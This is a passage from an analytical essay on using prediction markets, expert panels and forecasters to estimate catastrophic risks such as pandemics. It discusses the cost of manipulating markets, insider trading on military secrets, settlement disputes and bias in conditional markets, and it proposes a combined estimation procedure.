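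Prices corrected faster in markets with more traders. A third of the effect disappeared within a week where the number of traders was above average, compared with 17% elsewhere. In markets on questions that Metaculus also covered, 47% of the effect disappeared, compared with 23% in the others, though that difference could be due to chance. A follow-up in 110 markets that paid out real money gave similar results. Bets averaging less than $16 moved prices by four points, and some of the effect remained on each of the next six days.

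This contradicts earlier evidence. In 2003, Thomas Rietz, who helped run the Iowa market, told Lahart that daily trading "soon swamps" attempts to move its prices. But the Iowa market's election questions drew wide attention, whereas the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders.

### Why catastrophe is the hard case

Markets on catastrophe attract few traders because winners may wait decades for their money or never get it. False prices are also harder to expose because independent estimates of these risks differ by a factor of ten or more. Rasooly and Rozzi left questions with distant settlement dates out of their study, considering them less typical of other platforms, but noted that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

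Manipulation could be very cheap under Hanson's scoring rule. Suppose a sponsor opens a market on whether a catastrophe will occur by 2100, with a starting probability of 1%, the liquidity parameter b set at 100, and payments in dollars.

| Trade | Stake | Profit if no catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator raises the price from 1% to 3% | $2.04 | −$2.04 |
| Honest trader returns it from 3% to 1% | $109.86 | $2.04 |
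| Manipulator lowers the price from 1% to 0.1% | $230.26 | $0.90 |

A campaigner could triple the published risk for about $2. To correct the price, another trader would have to lock up $110 until 2100 for a profit of $2, and would lose the $110 if the catastrophe happened. Even if a sponsor made the market 1,000 times larger, tripling the price would cost only $2,041, which a lobby group could easily afford.

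The last row is more worrying. An industry that wanted to make its product look safe would have to put up more money, but it would get that money back with a small profit unless the catastrophe happened. If the true risk is 1%, it loses $1.41 on average but comes out ahead 99 times in 100. Honest traders receive the subsidy only after the disaster, when it is too late to improve the price.

### People who know, and people who decide

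Some traders can influence the event they are betting on. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, modelled two people whose votes determine what a contract pays. The first person trades, and the second may get a chance to trade before they both vote. If the second is unlikely to trade, the first does best by trading on an estimate of both votes, and the price is informative. If the second is likely enough to trade, the first moves the price only part of the way, leaving the second a profit for voting the same way. The price then divides the winnings between them and reveals almost nothing about what they know. In one worked example, this happens once the second person has about a 5% chance of trading.

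In the model, people care only about their bets, whereas a general deciding whether to attack has larger concerns. Nobody would start a nuclear war to win a contract if the war would prevent them from collecting. The danger that someone will cause an event to profit from it is greater for small events that might lead to a catastrophe, because one person can sometimes cause them and still collect.

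Foreknowledge is the more common problem. Hanson welcomed it in 2003, telling Lahart that if a terrorist revealed a plot by betting on it, paying "a few tens of dollars" for the information would be a bargain. The sums are now much larger, and some bets draw on US government secrets. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, took part in the raid, according to *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (ABC News, 2026).

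Van Dyke asked the judge to dismiss the case, and prosecutors opposed him. He is now due to stand trial in New York, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*. One question left for the trial is whether the contracts count as "swaps", a type of contract that US commodities law covers.

He may not be the only one. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, identified more than 150 Polymarket accounts that may have traded on inside information about the US military. In *Online prediction market traders make millions betting on U.S. military operations* (CBS, 2026), analysts pointed to suspicious timing and high win rates. Win rates alone are weak evidence, because if 10,000 people each guessed on five even-odds bets,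 about 310 would win all five. A large bet just before a secret raid is harder to explain by luck.

Insiders' bets make the price more accurate, but they can also warn an enemy. The research group found that other traders copied the suspicious accounts, which would strengthen the signal. Someone could therefore start a false alarm by placing a bet that looked like an insider's and letting the copycats move the price further.

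Polymarket has responded by increasing its internal monitoring (ABC News, *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026) and by referring dozens of its traders to the Justice Department. A market on engineered pandemics would face the same choice about whether to let insiders trade. A technician who knew about a laboratory leak would have the most valuable information of any trader. Banning her would keep that information out of the price, but letting her trade would give her a reason to stay silent until she had finished buying. In 2003, Wyden advised anyone with inside knowledge of an attack to call the FBI.

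### Contracts on war and death

Since 2010, US law has allowed the CFTC to ban a contract on terrorism, assassination or war if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC regulation goes further and prohibits exchanges from listing contracts that involve, relate to or refer to those subjects. In March 2026, the commission asked for public comments on how it should regulate prediction markets. Polymarket's international exchange, which lists contracts on war, operates outside the US licensing system.

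Exchanges also remove markets in response to public anger, without an order from a regulator. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Polymarket took down a market on when a nuclear weapon would next be detonated, after an outcry online. The market covered an early step towards catastrophe, so it could have settled while money still had value. A government might have wanted to know its price during the war.

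Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, tries to stop its customers profiting from death. It had listed a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. After air strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, holders of "yes" contracts expected $1 per contract. Kalshi instead applied a clause on death and settled at the last price before he died, and some customers sued. Such a clause would make a market on mass death useless, because if the exchange pays out at the market's own earlier price, traders have no reason to make that price match the true risk.

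Political connections add to the distrust. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, became an adviser to Kalshi in January 2025 and to Polymarket that August, when his investment firm put money into it. His father appoints the members of the CFTC. In July 2025 the commission and the Justice Department closed investigations of Polymarket that had begun under Joe Biden. There is no public evidence that these connections have changed a price or a settlement, and the Justice Department has since prosecuted Van Dyke. But Alexander argues for markets because people of all parties can accept the price without trusting any authority. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump family now has a reason to doubt the exchanges, much as many Republicans doubt climate scientists.

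### Who decides what happened?

Traders also have to trust whoever settles the contract. People bet more than $10 million on Polymarket on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. In January 2026 American forces entered the country, seized Maduro and flew him out, and President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela. Many traders thought they had won, but Polymarket said that the contract required an operation meant to establish control of territory and that a raid to seize one man didn't qualify.

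The decision was defensible on the contract's wording, but governments also disputed, on political and legal grounds, whether the raid was an invasion. An exchange that rules on such a question takes a side in the dispute. If it defers to an official body instead, that body's politics will influence how the market resolves.

Settlement can also limit what a market covers. Hanson's team wanted to cover the whole world but restricted itself to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, charged so much to judge how much instability had occurred in each country. Judging a catastrophe would be harder. A government might deny that a pandemic came from its laboratory, or a company might deny that its AI had caused a disaster, and large payments would depend on who was believed.

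### Do people believe the price?

Good survey evidence on public trust in prediction markets is scarce. Asking people whether they approve of betting on war wouldn't measure that trust, since someone can find a market distasteful and still think its price is accurate.

In *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and Maciver tested whether betting could change people's views on climate change. In their first study, 143 Americans, about half of them climate sceptics, either bet on climate events for about a month or did nothing. Betting had no overall effect on how worried they were about climate change. Those who won their bets became more concerned and those who lost became less so, which suggests that people judged climate change partly by their own luck.

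The second study had 664 participants with less extreme views. They received one question a day for 35 days, either on the climate or on sport and entertainment. Those who bet on the climate ended up slightly more concerned than the others, by 0.08 standard deviations, and slightly more supportive of action. The effect on support was larger among conservatives. Knowledge improved much more, by about 1.6 correct answers on a 20-question test.

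The main effect on attitudes is small, and the study counted only people who had placed at least 15 bets. It also measured concern about the climate rather than trust in the market. Most citizens would see the price in the news without betting, and neither study shows that this would change their minds. A market on catastrophe also couldn't give its bettors daily results to learn from.

Suspicion of manipulation does more damage than the record of actual manipulation would justify. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which eight traders held clues about which of three situations was real, and four "managers" saw the prices and voted on a policy. When no manipulators were present, the situation with the highest price was the real one more than 90% of the time. But managers who knew only that there was a 50% chance of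 manipulation were reluctant to rely on the prices, and earned 37% less than they could have with the right policy. When manipulators were present, the managers earned less than if they had ignored the market.

An opponent could therefore discredit a market without moving its price, by persuading officials that somebody might have moved it. The Romney trader and the suspicious bets on military raids make that easy to believe.

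No study seems to have compared public trust in a real prediction market with trust in an expert panel on the same question. The closest is a 2020 experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu. As Choo and colleagues describe it, participants pooled information either by talking in groups or by trading in markets, and some had a reason to mislead the others. The markets produced better answers, but both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

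## Can a market and a panel be combined?

An official who sees a pandemic contract priced at 5% learns nothing about what might cause the pandemic or how to prevent it. A panel's report can explain both, but the IPCC's last mitigation report came out six and a half years into its cycle, and nobody scores the authors' judgement afterwards. In the most promising combination, a panel writes the questions, explains the dangers and estimates what each policy would do, while forecasters with good records supply the probabilities. Political pressure could still affect this system, mainly through the choice of questions and the funding.

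Hsu (2014), a law professor who designed a market for climate outcomes, wanted it to add to climate research rather than replace it, because a price shows what traders expect but not why. Saana Jukola and Henrik Roeland Visser made the same point as a criticism. They argued that peer reviewers give reasons and point out flaws that authors can then fix, so science would lose something essential if it produced only probabilities.

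Hanson replied in *More Prediction Market Criticism* that nobody proposes to stop scientists from criticising one another, which they did long before peer review became common. That is a fair answer for a market that runs alongside ordinary science, but somebody still has to turn the criticism into advice a minister can use, and a market doesn't pay anyone to do that. *Deliberative Prediction Markets* defends a design that gives traders more reason to reveal what they know. The paper concedes that its argument rests on a simple model and that field experiments would be more useful than a better model.

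### Thicke's objections

Mike Thicke of Bard College gave three reasons to doubt markets on scientific questions in *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017). Hanson objected in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection* that Thicke had compared markets with an ideal instead of with science's current institutions.

Thicke's first reason was that scientific questions often take decades to answer, while markets work best over short periods. Few people trade in long-running markets, and their prices tend to drift towards 50%. Hanson replied that forecasters can reverse a distortion if they know its size, and that accuracy is easier to reward in the short term under any institution. His second point is right, and it applies to panels too. His first is weaker for catastrophes, because delay and uncollectable payouts distort the price in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

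Hsu's own market would have shortened the wait. A small carbon tax would rise or fall each year with a basket of six measures, including temperature, sea level and the number of strong hurricanes. Companies could buy permits that exempted them from the tax in one future year. If traders expected the climate to worsen, they would expect a higher tax and pay more for the permits. Companies would have a reason to trade because they would otherwise owe the tax.

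*A prediction market for climate outcomes?* (2011), a Marginal Revolution blog post, doubted that any such basket would be steady enough, and asked why a tax should change every year when emissions may take 30 to 100 years to affect the climate. Hsu would average the basket over several years, which deals with the unsteadiness but not the lag. The scheme also has no obvious equivalent for a pandemic or a nuclear war, since neither produces yearly readings.

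The second objection was that a market needs a question somebody can settle, and rewording a question to meet that requirement can change its meaning. A contract on average surface air temperature may look like a contract on global warming, but the two can diverge, and only readers who know the subject will notice. Hanson answered that abstracts and news reports mislead outsiders in the same way.

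Hsu chose measures that are hard to manipulate or dispute. He left out forest fires and flooding because they depend on public policy as well as the climate. Even a measure that looks simple can mislead. Suppose hurricanes cause $10 billion of damage in each of two years, but the share of property with insurance falls from 50% to 40%. Insurance payouts would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion even though the damage was the same. Hsu would correct for this by dividing payouts by the insured share. Traders are unlikely to do this work for a question they didn't write, which is a good reason to give the work to a panel.

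Thicke's third concern was that markets could harm research. Scientists who hoped to profit might prefer short-term, measurable projects, or hold back data until they had traded on it. Hanson replied that every reward in science distracts people from something else and gives them reasons to keep secrets. Thicke answered that if science already favours short-term work too much, that is no reason to add another incentive for it.

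The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the exchange in *Who's afraid of prediction markets?* (2018). He thought Thicke had raised real issues and had not held markets to a standard of perfection, but he found the objections "more theoretical than actual". How much they matter depends mostly on the scale of the market. Thicke worried about markets that might replace research grants. A market with a subsidy of a few hundred thousand dollars is unlikely to redirect a field, though it might tempt one researcher to delay a result for a month.

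### Who pays for the evidence?

Traders on scientific questions mostly use evidence that other people have paid for. Peng (2015), in *Prediction Markets for Science*, objected that most people who bet on an experiment don't run experiments themselves, so they contribute opinions rather than new data. The traders in temperature futures likewise seem to have relied on government-funded climate models.

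If a government cut that funding, the market could still seem to work well. Suppose that disease surveillance shows each year whether the risk of a pandemic is 1% or 9%, and that the two are equally likely. With surveillance, the price is 1% in half of the years and 9% in the others. Without it, the price stays at 5%, and the government no longer knows which years are dangerous. In both cases pandemics happen as often as the prices imply, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong. The average Brier score would rise only from 0.0459 to 0.0475, a difference too small to detect in any realistic number of years.

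Traders could in principle pay for the surveillance, as Hanson's imaginary physics laboratory paid for its measurement. Under his scoring rule, a trader who found the price at 5% and learned the true risk would gain about 0.019 × b on average, where b is the number that sets the market's size. To cover a $1 million surveillance programme, b would have to be about $52 million. The sponsor would lose only $1 million on average but would need about $156 million in reserve in case a pandemic happened, so it would be much easier to pay for the surveillance directly.

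*Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* describes another proposal, from Scott Alexander, in which anyone could post a theory, such as "grapes cure cancer", and a tax of about 10% on winnings would pay for experiments to test it. Public science funders would subsidise some of the markets. Raising $1 million from the tax alone would require $10 million in winnings, but Kalshi's early Covid-19 questions attracted very little money.

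A market is a poor backup for a panel when the science behind it loses funding, because both depend on the same laboratories and monitoring stations. Subsidising a market question does make it harder for a government to punish a particular laboratory, as Hanson pointed out in 1990, because the funder doesn't choose who answers the question or how. The government could still refuse to fund the question.

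### Betting on what a policy would do

Governments need to know how much a policy would reduce a risk, as well as how large the risk is. Lucas and Mormann (2019), in *Betting on Climate Policy*, propose conditional markets, in which bets are refunded unless a stated condition is met. In their example, a contract pays $1 for every 100 million metric tons of carbon that American transport emits in 2030, so a price of $20 implies a forecast of 2 billion tons. One version counts only if the government funds research into more efficient petrol engines, and another counts only if it doesn't. The difference between the two prices is meant to show how much the research would reduce emissions.

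The same method could compare the risk of a pandemic with and without a new vaccine programme. But the difference might reflect why the government adopted the programme. Suppose the government has secret intelligence about whether the world is dangerous or calm, and the programme would halve the risk in either case. In this example, everybody knows the invented figures below.

| | Dangerous (20% likely) | Calm (80% likely) |
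|---|---|---|
| Risk of a pandemic without the programme | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the programme | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the government adopts it | 90% | 10% |

Traders don't have the intelligence, but they know that the government is much more likely to act if the world is dangerous. The correct prices are therefore

with the programme: (0.2 × 0.9 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1%) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 7.2%

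without it: (0.2 × 0.1 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.9 × 2%) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.5%

A minister who compared the two prices would conclude that the programme nearly triples the risk, when the programme actually halves it. No trader has made a mistake, and more trading wouldn't help.

Lucas and Mormann acknowledge this problem and describe a second version that can arise without secret information. If only a president who cares about the climate would subsidise carbon capture, traders will expect other climate policies to accompany the subsidy, and the price will reflect the combined effect. They suggest letting officials with private information trade, or giving the decision to someone who has none. They consider the problem no more daunting than those of existing methods. That may be true of engine research, but governments often hold secret information about weapons and disease outbreaks, and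 the people who have it usually can't trade on it.

Their simplest remedy is to tie the decision to market prices. The government would announce in advance that it will fund the programme if prices predict a large enough benefit, so its secret reasons would no longer affect the choice. But anyone who could move the price could then choose the policy. Lucas and Mormann would average prices over a period to guard against brief spikes, and they advise against using such markets for important decisions until they have a strong record.

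A lottery would solve the problem in the example. If a government adopted or rejected the programme at random, the correct prices would be 2.8% with it and 5.6% without it, reflecting its true effect. Few governments would decide on a national vaccine programme that way. They would do better to ask a panel to estimate the programme's effect from trials and models, and to use forecasters for the overall risk.

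### Dividing the work

The simplest combination has one group write and settle the questions and another forecast the answers. Anna Dreber and her colleagues' *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) describes a project that used this arrangement. Forecasters bet on whether 3,000 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up. An independent team chose the findings and planned to test about 200 at random. Since nobody knew which ones the team would test, forecasters had a reason to take all 3,000 seriously. A panel could save money in the same way by writing 100 questions about early signs of danger and settling a random ten.

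The panel could settle the market's questions itself, provided its members don't bet. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) designed a method for judges who might secretly hold bets. Each judge answers yes or no without seeing the other answers, and a one-dollar contract pays out in proportion to the share who said yes. With ten judges, one dishonest answer can change the payout by at most ten cents. A trading fee funds payments to judges whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Freeman and colleagues show that honesty is each judge's best strategy if the others are honest, the question is clear enough and no judge has too much at stake. But traders are then predicting the judges' answers, so suspicion that a government was influencing the judges would affect the price long before settlement.

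Under this arrangement, governments would gain most by influencing which questions are asked. A country with a poorly run laboratory might press the panel not to ask about laboratory leaks, much as some governments have tried to keep subjects out of IPCC outlines. The panel could let anyone submit questions and could publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. Governments or foundations would have to fund the prizes and the settlement, and they should pay before the first forecast. Otherwise a funder could cancel an unwelcome question, as the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market.

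A second rule would make the panel explain any large gap between its estimate and the forecasters'. The rule should measure the gap as a ratio, because the difference between 1% and 3% matters more than the difference between 41% and 43%. The panel could, for example, have 30 days to explain any estimate more than twice or less than half the forecast.

Jukola and Visser doubted that anyone could reliably explain a market's forecast afterwards, because several explanations may fit the same trades. Here the panel would explain its own estimate, which it understands better. It should still record that estimate and its reasons before seeing the market's forecast, so that it can't invent reasons for a difference between the two or copy the forecast to avoid explaining one. This would take some staff time, which the panel's ordinary budget could cover. Governments could still press the panel to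 dismiss an alarming forecast, but the panel would have to give reasons that outsiders could check.

Publishing the two figures together might also reach more people than publishing either alone. Vandenbergh and Raimi, in *Energy and Climate Change*, hoped that a climate market would be credible to supporters of free markets who doubt climate science. Nobody has tested this with a market and a panel that disagree, and each side might quote only the figure it prefers.

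In the third arrangement, each panel member publishes a probability, and an outside body later scores it. This gives the panel a track record without requiring a market. Since catastrophes are too rare to score anyone on, members would also have to answer several dozen questions that settle within a year or two.

If members publish under their own names, governments could refuse to reappoint those who give awkward answers. Members could instead publish under code numbers known only to the scoring body. Funders should pay members for taking part, since large bonuses for accuracy could tempt them to keep useful evidence from one another. The scoring body needs separate funding so that the panel doesn't pay for its own assessment.

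### From a question to a published estimate

The three arrangements can work together. Suppose a government wants to know the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 10 million people within the next five years. The estimates below are invented, except the one based on past pandemics.

The panel first has to define the event, including how deaths will be counted. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, the answer would be "no" on the first measure and "yes" on the second. The panel writes, "Will any single pathogen cause more than 10 million deaths above its previous five-year average between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031?" It names three research groups in different countries to estimate the deaths and commits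 to using the middle estimate, so that no government can change the answer by hiding deaths. It allows until the end of 2033 for the data to arrive.

The 12 members then record their probabilities and reasons privately. Meanwhile, 100 forecasters with good records work in teams on the same question. The panel also publishes a simple baseline for readers, based on how often such events have happened. The two clear cases since 1918 are that year's influenza and Covid-19. Two cases in 109 years imply a chance of about 9% over five years, though two cases are a weak basis for an estimate.

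A sponsor could also open a market. With b at $100,000 and an opening price of 5%, the sponsor would need about $300,000 in reserve. Anyone could double the price to 10%, and would lose about $5,400 if no pandemic followed and nobody corrected the price. The panel therefore publishes the market's average price over a month as a check, but leaves it out of the main estimate.

| Source | Chance of the pandemic |
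|---|---|
| Past frequency | 9% |
| Forecasters (median) | 5% |
| Market (average over a month) | 6% |
| Panel (median) | 12% |
| Panel (lowest and highest) | 3% and 30% |

The panel's median is more than twice the forecasters', so the panel has to explain the gap. It asks both groups to divide their estimates by cause. The panel attributes six points to natural outbreaks and six to engineered or escaped pathogens, while the forecasters attribute four points to the first and one to the second. Most of the dispute is therefore about laboratories and weapons. The panel publishes its evidence on both and adds a question that will settle sooner, on whether investigators will trace an outbreak of more than 100 cases to a laboratory by the end of 2028. A government with something to hide is most likely to object at this point, so the panel should have the power to add questions without government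 permission.

The headline figure, 8.5%, is the average of the panel's median and the forecasters' median. The panel chose this formula before anyone made a forecast, when no government could know which formula would suit it. The report prints both medians beside the average because 8.5% alone would not show that the groups disagreed.

The government can then test a decision against both figures. Suppose the panel estimates, from trials and models, that a $10 billion vaccine programme would cut the risk by a tenth. A pandemic of this kind would kill at least 10 million people, so the programme would save at least 50,000 lives on average if the forecasters are right and 120,000 if the panel is. At $1 million a life, it is worth the money either way. A $100 billion programme would be worth the money on the panel's figure but might not be on the forecasters', so the government would need to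 examine the evidence on laboratories closely.

Both groups update their estimates every three months, and the outside body scores them on the shorter questions as they settle. The main question concerns a single event, so its outcome will be only modest evidence about which group's estimate was better. If no pandemic of this size happens by the end of 2031, that outcome will have been only 1.08 times as likely on the forecasters' figure as on the panel's. If one does happen, it will have been 2.4 times as likely on the panel's figure as on the forecasters'.
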